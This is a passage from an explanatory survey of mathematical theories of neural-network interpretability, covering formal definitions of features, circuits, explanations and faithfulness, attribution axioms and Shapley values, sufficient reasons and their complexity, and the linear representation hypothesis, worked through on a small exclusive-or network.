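# Mathematical theories of interpretability: formal definitions of explanation, features, circuits and faithfulness

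## Networks, interventions and the four things to be defined

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the numbers a network computes between input and output, and the parts that compute them. Researchers in this branch have located small groups of components that carry out recognisable tasks, and have extracted millions of candidate units of meaning from large language models. They still have no agreed mathematical definition of an explanation of a network. The position paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) notes that the field "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists as an open problem what it means to understand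 a network mechanistically, and whether one behaviour should have a single correct description or may have several.

Mathematical theories of interpretability are attempts to fill this gap. Most define at least one of four things: a feature, a circuit, an explanation, and the faithfulness of an explanation to the network. All four definitions use a few terms for describing networks.

### How a network computes

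A neural network is a composition of simpler functions called layers. A network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the network's weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input is called an activation, and each entry is often called a neuron.

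The running example is a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs a and b are bits. Its first layer computes two numbers, h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is h1 − 2·h2, which counts as 1 when it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
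| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the two inputs differ, so the network computes exclusive-or. It could not do this without ReLU because, as Ma (2025) explains in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, the two inputs that should yield 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Arithmetic gives the same result. For any linear function g(a, b) = p + qa + rb, g(0,0) + g(1,1) equals g(0,1) + g(1,0), but exclusive-or requires the first sum to be below 1 and the second to be at least 1.

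Language models mostly use a larger design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. These vectors form the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Layer k does this in two steps, which Barez and colleagues write, leaving out some rescaling, as

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k. Attn is attention, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. Unrolling the two equations shows that the residual stream at any layer is the initial token vectors plus everything that attention and the perceptrons have added so far. Researchers rely heavily on this sum to split an activation into one contribution per component. The contributions are not independent, because what a late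 perceptron adds depends on everything that earlier components added.

An input distribution determines which inputs count, and how much. In practice it is usually a finite set of prompts that all test the same ability. A much-studied set tests indirect-object identification, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call any such subset of inputs a task.

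An intervention overwrites an internal value during a run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's information by setting the component to zero, to its mean over many inputs, or to its value on another input. In the exclusive-or network, setting h2 to 0 and then computing h1 − 2·h2 as before is a zero ablation. Ablations support causal claims about necessity and sufficiency. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the ablation of everything outside the set.

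### Why a known function still needs explaining

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of explaining a neural network to its complexity, since its formula is available in full and anyone with access can record every weight and activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same point using the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed to study any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. People have essentially complete knowledge of a neural network's implementation but lack knowledge of its algorithm.

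A network's weights determine its algorithm, but not in a form that anyone can use, much as a compiled program determines everything a computer will do but gives a reader very little insight into why. Someone who has only the weights can find the output for any particular input by running the network. It is much harder to work out from several billion numbers whether the network relies on a shortcut, or what it will do on a kind of input that nobody has tried. There is often no human-written algorithm to compare the network with. Simon and colleagues invite the reader to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats given the pixel values of a photograph, and they say the difficulty of doing so is the reason deep learning exists.

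### Feature, circuit, explanation, faithfulness

According to Simon and colleagues, many researchers use working assumptions in place of definitions. These researchers assume that networks encode the state of internal variables, called features, in their activations, that successive layers combine features in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms that people can follow to some degree. The general picture is clear enough, but each of its terms is hard to define precisely.

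A feature is a unit of information said to be encoded in activations. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on it. They deliberately leave open whether the structure is a direction, a curved surface or something else. Their definition also depends on the word "concept", which they explain as a distinct, reusable unit of information, so much of the difficulty lies in defining a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that researchers often call features "semantically meaningful" without a formal criterion. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes a research programme that aims, among other things, to define "feature" without assuming that features are directions.

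A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Formally, it is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which nodes are components or features and edges are the flow of information between them. But every subgraph meets that description, including useless ones. Calling a subgraph the circuit *for* a behaviour is a claim about its faithfulness, so the definition of a circuit is incomplete without a definition of faithfulness.

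Researchers agree even less on what sort of object an explanation is. Sun and Toneva take it to be a succinct algorithmic process behind the model's decisions on a task. Others offer a score for each part of the input, or a graph of labelled features. Explanations of different types are hard to compare, and Sun and Toneva state that "there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation".

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses of the word. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network on a stated set of inputs. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's.

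Sun and Toneva show that networks can solve the same task by different methods. They wrote six transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare the result with the ordered sequence. Two count to detect duplicates, since a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no duplicates must contain each number once. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer that keep its method, and all 600 networks were more than 96 per cent accurate. If a researcher explained one of the counting networks by saying "it sorts the list and checks the order", the explanation would predict nearly every output correctly but be wrong about the network's method. Testing more inputs from the same task would hardly help to reveal this error, because the sorting explanation predicts nearly the same outputs as the counting method produces.

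So explanatory faithfulness is the more demanding standard, and it is also harder to define formally. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the value it assigns to each layer closely matches the network's activation there. But an algorithm's intermediate value may be a sorted list or a truth value, while an activation is a long vector, so comparing them requires a translation between the two. One developed answer is causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions on the algorithm with those of matching interventions on the network. The definition also depends on layers, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that the boundaries between layers need not coincide with the steps of the computation, since the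 same computation can often be spread over more layers or squeezed into fewer.

### Five choices behind every definition

Defining any of these four things requires choosing what to explain, which inputs and interventions to consider, how to measure error, and how to limit the explanation's complexity. Authors often make some of these choices without stating them. Two definitions that seem to disagree about what an explanation is may differ only in these choices.

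The thing to be explained can be a single output, such as the word a network produced for one prompt, or an ability the network shows across thousands of prompts. Explanations can also be built from different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list individual neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of whole populations of neurons, and trajectories over time. They warn that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method happened to return a promising result, and they recommend treating the level as a hypothesis to test.

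A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on the inputs used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits found on one task and then tested on another. In the language model GPT-2, a circuit found on indirect-object identification scored 0.63 on that task and 0.24 on a second task. A circuit found on the second task scored 0.60 on that task and −0.47 on indirect-object identification. A third circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.63 on both. A score therefore means very little without its set of inputs, and on this evidence "the circuit for indirect-object identification" may not refer to a single circuit even when the network, method and size are fixed.

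Interventions are the choice with the longest history outside machine learning. Hu and colleagues recall work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, whereas permanently destroying it caused a deficit from which the birds recovered, so how essential the region looks depends on the intervention. Similarly, after an ablation in a network, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Copying activations from one run into another can also give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input. A researcher who makes no interventions can still record activations and compare them with an explanation's intermediate values. However, this does not show whether the network uses the information, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a variable may be decodable from an activation and yet play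 no part in producing the behaviour.

Then there is the measure of error. An explanation that fails on one input in a thousand has an excellent average score, and under a worst-case measure it simply fails. Most evaluations use averages. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness by the worst case instead, for the more readable networks that researchers build to stand in for parts of a model. One such stand-in is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation h from a small number of active units. Writing SAE(h) for the rebuilt version, they require that, for every h in a stated set,

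‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

The norm on the left is the largest error in any single coordinate. They call the stand-in faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but don't specify a threshold. For an early layer of GPT-2 they verified a bound below 1. They also observed that adversarial rewording of the input moves the model's own residual stream by about as much, so it is hard to tell whether 1 is small here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a more general point, which they credit to Vaintrob, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also name the metric that defines precision.

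The remaining choice, the limit on complexity, is the easiest to forget. Some limit on size is needed because every network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. It agrees with itself on all inputs, under all interventions and by every measure of error, but it explains nothing. Simplicity alone is not enough either, since "a mathematical function" is a valid but empty description of any component, as Gauderis and colleagues point out. They propose fixing a tolerance for error first and then looking for the simplest explanation within it. This requires a measure of simplicity, which they concede is harder to define than error because it depends on who is reading and for what purpose. Making an explanation simpler can also make it less faithful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, warns that pushing harder for sparse features can make them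 look cleaner while discarding information that a causally faithful explanation needs.

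## Explaining a single prediction by its inputs

The oldest formal definitions of explanation explain one prediction at a time in terms of its input, without referring to the network's internal steps. Some use axioms to derive a score for each part of the input, and others use logic to derive a list of the parts that are enough to determine the output.

### Scores from axioms

An attribution method gives each entry of the input vector a number that represents its contribution to the output. Papers on attribution call these entries features, but "input variable" is less ambiguous because "feature" can also mean something encoded in activations, which a pixel is not.

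An obvious candidate for the score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the variable changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it fails on a network with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although x is the only variable there is. They also report that no empirical test they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network, or from the side effects of feeding the network altered data. So they started from axioms instead. Several of these refer to a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. With F for the network's function and x for the input, the axioms are:

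- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ in only one variable and F(x) ≠ F(x′), that variable gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b), or dummy: a variable on which F does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every input get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the scores for a·F₁ + b·F₂ are a times the scores for F₁ plus b times the scores for F₂.
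- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two variables never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal scores.

Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies all six. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the single-ReLU network with baseline 0, this gives x = 2 a score of 1, which is the whole change in output.

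Integrated gradients follows a straight line from x′ to x, and every other smooth path gives a different method. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, that these path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness together. They prove that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. But they acknowledge that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, so integrated gradients is unique only among methods that use one path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that later uniqueness proofs are limited in the same way, because each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

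The best-known average over paths is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. A characteristic function v(S) gives the amount that a group S can win without the others. The players join one at a time in a random order, and a player's Shapley value is the average rise in v when that player joins. For n players,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

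where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. This is the only division in which the shares add up to the total winnings, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and the shares for two games played together are the sums of the shares for each.

To explain a prediction, one treats the input variables as players and has to choose v. The usual choice is

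v(S) = E[ F(z) | z_S = x_S ]

This is the average output when the variables in S keep their actual values and the others vary at random. The popular tool SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, approximates Shapley values for this v. Another option is to set the absent variables to a baseline, but the resulting Shapley values can still differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output rises only once both variables have their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

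Implementation invariance is the axiom that most limits these methods as tools for mechanistic interpretability. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that, without the axiom, scores "may carry information about implementation aspects such as architecture". The axiom is meant to exclude this information, which is what mechanistic interpretability researchers are looking for. If a transformer that sorts and one that counts gave the same output on every list, integrated gradients and Shapley values would each assign the two models identical scores, so neither method can provide explanatory faithfulness.

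### Values that settle the output

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche proposed a different kind of explanation, a set of inputs that is enough to determine the prediction. In one of their examples, an admissions classifier rejects a student who has a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average. Those two attributes explain the rejection because no change to the student's other attributes would have altered it.

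Formally, a set S of input variables is sufficient for the prediction F(x) if

F(x_S ; z_rest) = F(x) for every z

Here the variables in S keep their values from x, and all the others take theirs from z. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. Darwiche and Hirth prove in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) that every decision has at least one. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation".

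A decision can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes. If F is "a or (b and c)" and all three inputs are 1, then {a} and {b, c} are both sufficient reasons. Neither contains a smaller sufficient set, but only {a} is as small as possible. Finding a sufficient reason is often much easier than finding a smallest one.

An absolute guarantee can also be too strict. A single odd combination of the other variables is enough to force one more variable into the reason, and the result may list most of the input. The probabilistic version requires only that

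Pr( F(z) = F(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

so that the prediction survives with probability at least δ when the variables outside S vary at random.

### The exclusive-or network at (0, 1)

For the input a = 0, b = 1, the exclusive-or network outputs 1. The methods explain this as follows.

| Method | Reference inputs | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
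| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | all four, equally likely | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sufficient reason | all four | included | included |

On the line from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a stays constant, so its score is 0. The sum a + b never exceeds 1, so h2 stays at 0 and the output equals b. The gradient with respect to b is therefore 1 along the whole line, and b's score is 1. Starting from (1, 1) instead reverses the scores, because only a changes along that line.

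With uniform reference inputs, the average output is 1/2 when neither value is known, and it is still 1/2 when only a = 0 or only b = 1 is known. It rises to 1 when both are known. The variable revealed second therefore gets 1/2 and the first gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each variable a Shapley value of 1/4.

The sufficient reason must contain both variables, because flipping either one alone changes the output. The probabilistic version also requires both when δ is above 1/2, but the empty set is enough when δ is 1/2 or less.

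These results are compatible because each describes a different property of the function. Integrated gradients divide the change in output between a chosen baseline and the input among the input variables. Shapley values with uniform inputs measure how much learning each value changes the expected output. A sufficient reason is a set of values that guarantees the output. "The output is 1 because of b" fairly summarizes the first row but would be false as a summary of the last. The choice of reference matters at least as much here as the choice of formula, since Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) equal the integrated gradients.

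### What a reader can infer from a score

A method can satisfy the axioms and still not help a reader predict how the network behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Suppose a reader wants to know whether raising a variable slightly would raise the output, and answers yes or no by applying some rule to the variable's score. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of a yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the probability of a no when no is correct. Someone who ignores the score and says yes with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, so "random guessing" in the theorem means that specificity equals one minus sensitivity.

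The theorem assumes a complete and linear attribution method, such as integrated gradients or SHAP. It also assumes a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, a rule based on the scores can fail to do better than random guessing.

An example with one variable shows why. Two networks both output 0 at the baseline, where the variable is 0, and 1 at the input, where it is 1. The first network's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the variable's score to be 1 for both networks. But if these trends continue past the input, raising the variable slightly increases the first network's output and decreases the second's, so a reader cannot predict the direction of the change from the score alone.

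The guarantee fails in the worst case over a class of models, so the theorem does not establish how informative scores are for trained networks. The limitation can also be avoided in some cases. In a linear model, a variable's integrated-gradients score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the score reveals the direction of the effect. For questions about very small changes, the plain gradient works, even though it fails sensitivity (a). A reader with a well-defined question can also run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such repeated queries can succeed where complete and linear scores fail. I think the practical lesson is to define the question before choosing a method.

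*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, machine-checked in the language Lean, that no ranking of input variables can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) when the variables are strongly correlated. Correlated variables can substitute for each other, so one model may rely more on the first of two variables while an equally good model relies more on the second. A single ranking that orders the two must then be wrong for at least one of the models.

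### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values mislead even when computed exactly. They call a variable relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Their example is a decision tree over four bits that outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. The only sufficient reason is x₂ = x₃ = x₄ = 0, which guarantees the output whatever x₁ is, so x₁ is irrelevant. But x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.17, the largest in absolute terms, while the other three variables have −0.12 each.

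They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant variable gets a larger absolute score than a relevant one on at least one input. In 1.9 per cent, an irrelevant variable gets the largest score on at least one input. Across all pairs of a function and an input, their figures come to about 10 per cent and 0.16 per cent.

The example refutes Shapley values as a measure of importance only if "important" means "relevant". The tree's output does depend on x₁ for other inputs, and learning that x₁ = 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so a score for influence on the average should reflect that.

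Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé give a more troubling example in *The Explanation Game* (2025). Its model predicts a quantity, which answers the objection that their earlier examples artificially treated class labels as numbers. In one version, the outputs are −2 at (0, 0), 2 at (0, 1), and 1 at both (1, 0) and (1, 1). At the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the output by itself, so x₂ then makes no difference. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/2 for x₂. The value for x₁ is zero because x₁ raises the average output by 1/2 if it joins first and lowers it by 1/2 if it joins second, and the two effects cancel. From the Shapley value alone, a reader can't distinguish x₁ from a variable with no effect.

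Other researchers responded to the criticism by replacing the Shapley formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues now keep the formula and attribute the problem to the characteristic function. They set v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 if it isn't. In the last example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the tree, x₁ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. An irrelevant variable always scores 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* takes the same approach. It sets out properties that a characteristic function should have and proposes several functions that satisfy some or all of them. Like sufficient reasons, the new scores are difficult to compute, because they require repeated tests of whether a set is sufficient.

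### The cost of finding a reason

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time bounded by a polynomial in its size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if any NP problem could be solved in a single step. A typical example is deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many solutions an equation has. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP is smaller than Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has proved either.

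*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to compare kinds of model on yes-or-no inputs. In this paper, a perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. It adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
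| Decide whether a sufficient set of at most k variables exists | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions that give output 1 | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A perceptron is easy to explain because each input raises or lowers the total separately. One can rank the inputs by the size of their effect, keep the top k, and check whether the prediction holds when the rest take the values least favorable to it. This method does not work for networks with hidden layers. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x" for a bit, and ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", so a multilayer network can reproduce any logical formula. Checking that its output never changes as the other inputs vary is then as hard as checking that a formula is always true. Searching for a small set of inputs that passes this check means asking whether some set exists for which every setting of the other inputs gives the same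 output, and this "exists, for all" form places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

Barceló and colleagues propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given task if the task is in a lower complexity class for the first. By this measure, trees and perceptrons are mostly more interpretable than multilayer networks, but neither of the two ranks above the other on every task. The researchers acknowledge that the measure covers only worst cases and depends on the choice of tasks. Small additions can also make a simple model hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a vote among five perceptrons.

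Explaining a whole model can be easier than explaining a single prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of variables that is sufficient for every input at once. For linear models, finding a smallest global reason is coNP-complete, while finding a smallest reason for a single prediction takes polynomial time. For decision trees and neural networks, the global problem is the easier one, because a global reason must contain every variable that ever affects the output. There is therefore only one minimal global set, whereas a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sets. However, the global set often includes nearly all the variables.

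*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) avoids some of these problems by averaging, over all inputs, the probability that a prediction stays the same when a set of variables is fixed, and requiring the average to be at least δ. For a single input, fixing one more variable can lower the probability. In the four-bit tree at (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0 with probability 13/16 when nothing is fixed, but only 5/8 once x₁ = 0. Fixing another variable never lowers the average, so an algorithm can delete variables one at a time until no single deletion is possible, and no smaller subset of the remaining variables will meet the threshold. With a finite dataset as the input distribution, this takes polynomial time even for neural networks, and the smallest set can be approximated to within a constant factor. For single predictions, the same paper proves that finding a minimal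 set is NP-hard and that no bounded approximation of the smallest set is possible.

According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), most methods for explaining single predictions of neural networks find a minimal sufficient set instead of a smallest one. They start with all the variables and drop one whenever a verification program proves that the rest are still sufficient, usually for changes within a fixed distance of the original input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up these checks by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output range contains the original's. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

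Another approach restricts the network. A neural additive model passes each variable through its own small network and adds up the results, so the variables don't interact. For these models, algorithms can find a smallest sufficient reason with a number of verification queries that grows linearly with the number of variables. Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the network unrestricted and test sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. Their test is fast and exact for the sample, but an input outside it can still show that the explanation is not sufficient.

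## What a feature is

Researchers must decide what counts as a feature before they can explain a network's internal steps. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and had reservations about each. Defining a feature as any function of the input makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". Defining it as any property that people understand excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but no chemist has recognised. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

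Most formal definitions of a feature describe its shape in activation space rather than what it represents. The main candidates are a single neuron, a direction, a subspace or curve spanning several dimensions, and a state of belief about the process that generated the data.

### Neurons and directions

Identifying each feature with one neuron is the simplest option, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In some parts of a network, single neurons also have no special status. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹ can change every coordinate of the vectors without changing the function the network computes. Elhage and colleagues argue that this is true of a transformer's residual stream. The perceptron layers are different because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which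 makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

The linear representation hypothesis replaces neurons with directions. If features f₁, f₂, … have directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation is the sum

h(x) = f₁(x)·W₁ + f₂(x)·W₂ + …

The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish stronger and weaker versions of the hypothesis for features that are either present (1) or absent (0). In the weak version, a flat boundary separates the activations of inputs that have the feature from those of inputs that lack it. In the strong version, some vector r satisfies

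|r·h(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x

The weak version allows the gap between the two groups to be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that another layer may then be unable to compute even "both features are present" in a linearly separable form. If the features are strongly represented, two neurons are enough to compute it in that form.

Even the strong version is permissive, as the exclusive-or network from earlier shows. Its hidden layer (h1, h2) linearly represents three features with no error: "a and b" is h2, "a or b" is h1 − h2, and exclusive-or is h1 − 2·h2. One can therefore describe the output as "the number of ones, minus twice *and*" or as "*or* minus *and*". Both descriptions use linearly represented features, so the definition can't be used to choose between them.

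### Directions defined by pairs of words

The term "linear representation" had at least three meanings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out to connect in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. One was that vector differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel. Another was that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can measure a concept. A third was that steering, or adding a vector to an activation, changes the concept in the output.

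Their theory covers the last step of a language model. The model has turned the context x into a vector λ(x), it stores a vector γ(y) for each word y, and it assigns probabilities by

P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x)·γ(y) )

They specify a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include (king, queen) and (man, woman). The concept has the direction γ̄ if the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of γ̄ for every pair. The link to measurement then takes one line:

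log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = λ(x)·( γ(queen) − γ(king) ) = α λ(x)·γ̄

The positive number α depends on the pair, but the direction does not, so γ̄ works as a probe for the concept.

Steering adds a vector λ̄ to the context vector, which changes this log ratio by α λ̄·γ̄. A good steering vector has a positive dot product with the direction of the target concept and a dot product of zero with the direction of every causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary freely while the target stays fixed. For example, if male⇒female has the direction (1, 0) and English⇒French has the direction (1, 1), adding (1, 0) to the context vector favours "queen" over "king" but also favours French words over English ones. Adding (1, −1) favours "queen" just as much without favouring either language, because (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0.

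So the vector that measures a concept can be the wrong vector for changing it. This is one possible reason for a failure that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, where a probe is accurate but steering along its direction does not reliably change behaviour. They define a feature as a subspace and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence.

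Park and colleagues also show that the angle between two concepts has no fixed meaning. If someone multiplies every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, all the probabilities stay the same but the angles change. Since the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it cannot determine the angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. Under this assumption they use

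⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The steering vector is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, so one set of word pairs yields both a probe and a steering vector. Other inner products would also satisfy their conditions, and they say that they have no principle for choosing among them.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2. For every concept except thing⇒part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. Adding increasing amounts of the male⇒female steering vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

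The definition is precise because it is narrow, and it does not cover intermediate layers, the main interest of mechanistic interpretability. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the definition requires single-token pairs, which a concept such as truthfulness does not have, and that one pair can illustrate several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the definition does not naturally extend to the Golden Gate Bridge feature found in one of Anthropic's Claude models, since the bridge has no opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without natural contrasts, such as "is an animal". It represents these concepts as vectors and categories as polytopes, which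 generalize polygons to higher dimensions.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions and polytopes in these papers occur almost everywhere, even where they should not. If so, the geometry is weak evidence that a model has organised its concepts meaningfully. The steering results depend less on the geometry because they measure changes in the model's output.

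*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why features should appear as directions, assuming that hidden yes-or-no variables generate text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one, and that they differ in which representations they treat as the same. If representations before and after multiplication by A are treated as the same, the ordinary angle between two features can't be treated as a fact about the model.

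### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts do not fit on a line. Days of the week form a cycle, and any line has two ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that maps some subset of inputs to vectors with one or more dimensions. This would let anyone glue two unrelated features together and call the result two-dimensional, so they add a test of irreducibility. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

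- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- The distribution is a mixture of two that do not overlap, and b is constantly zero in one of them.

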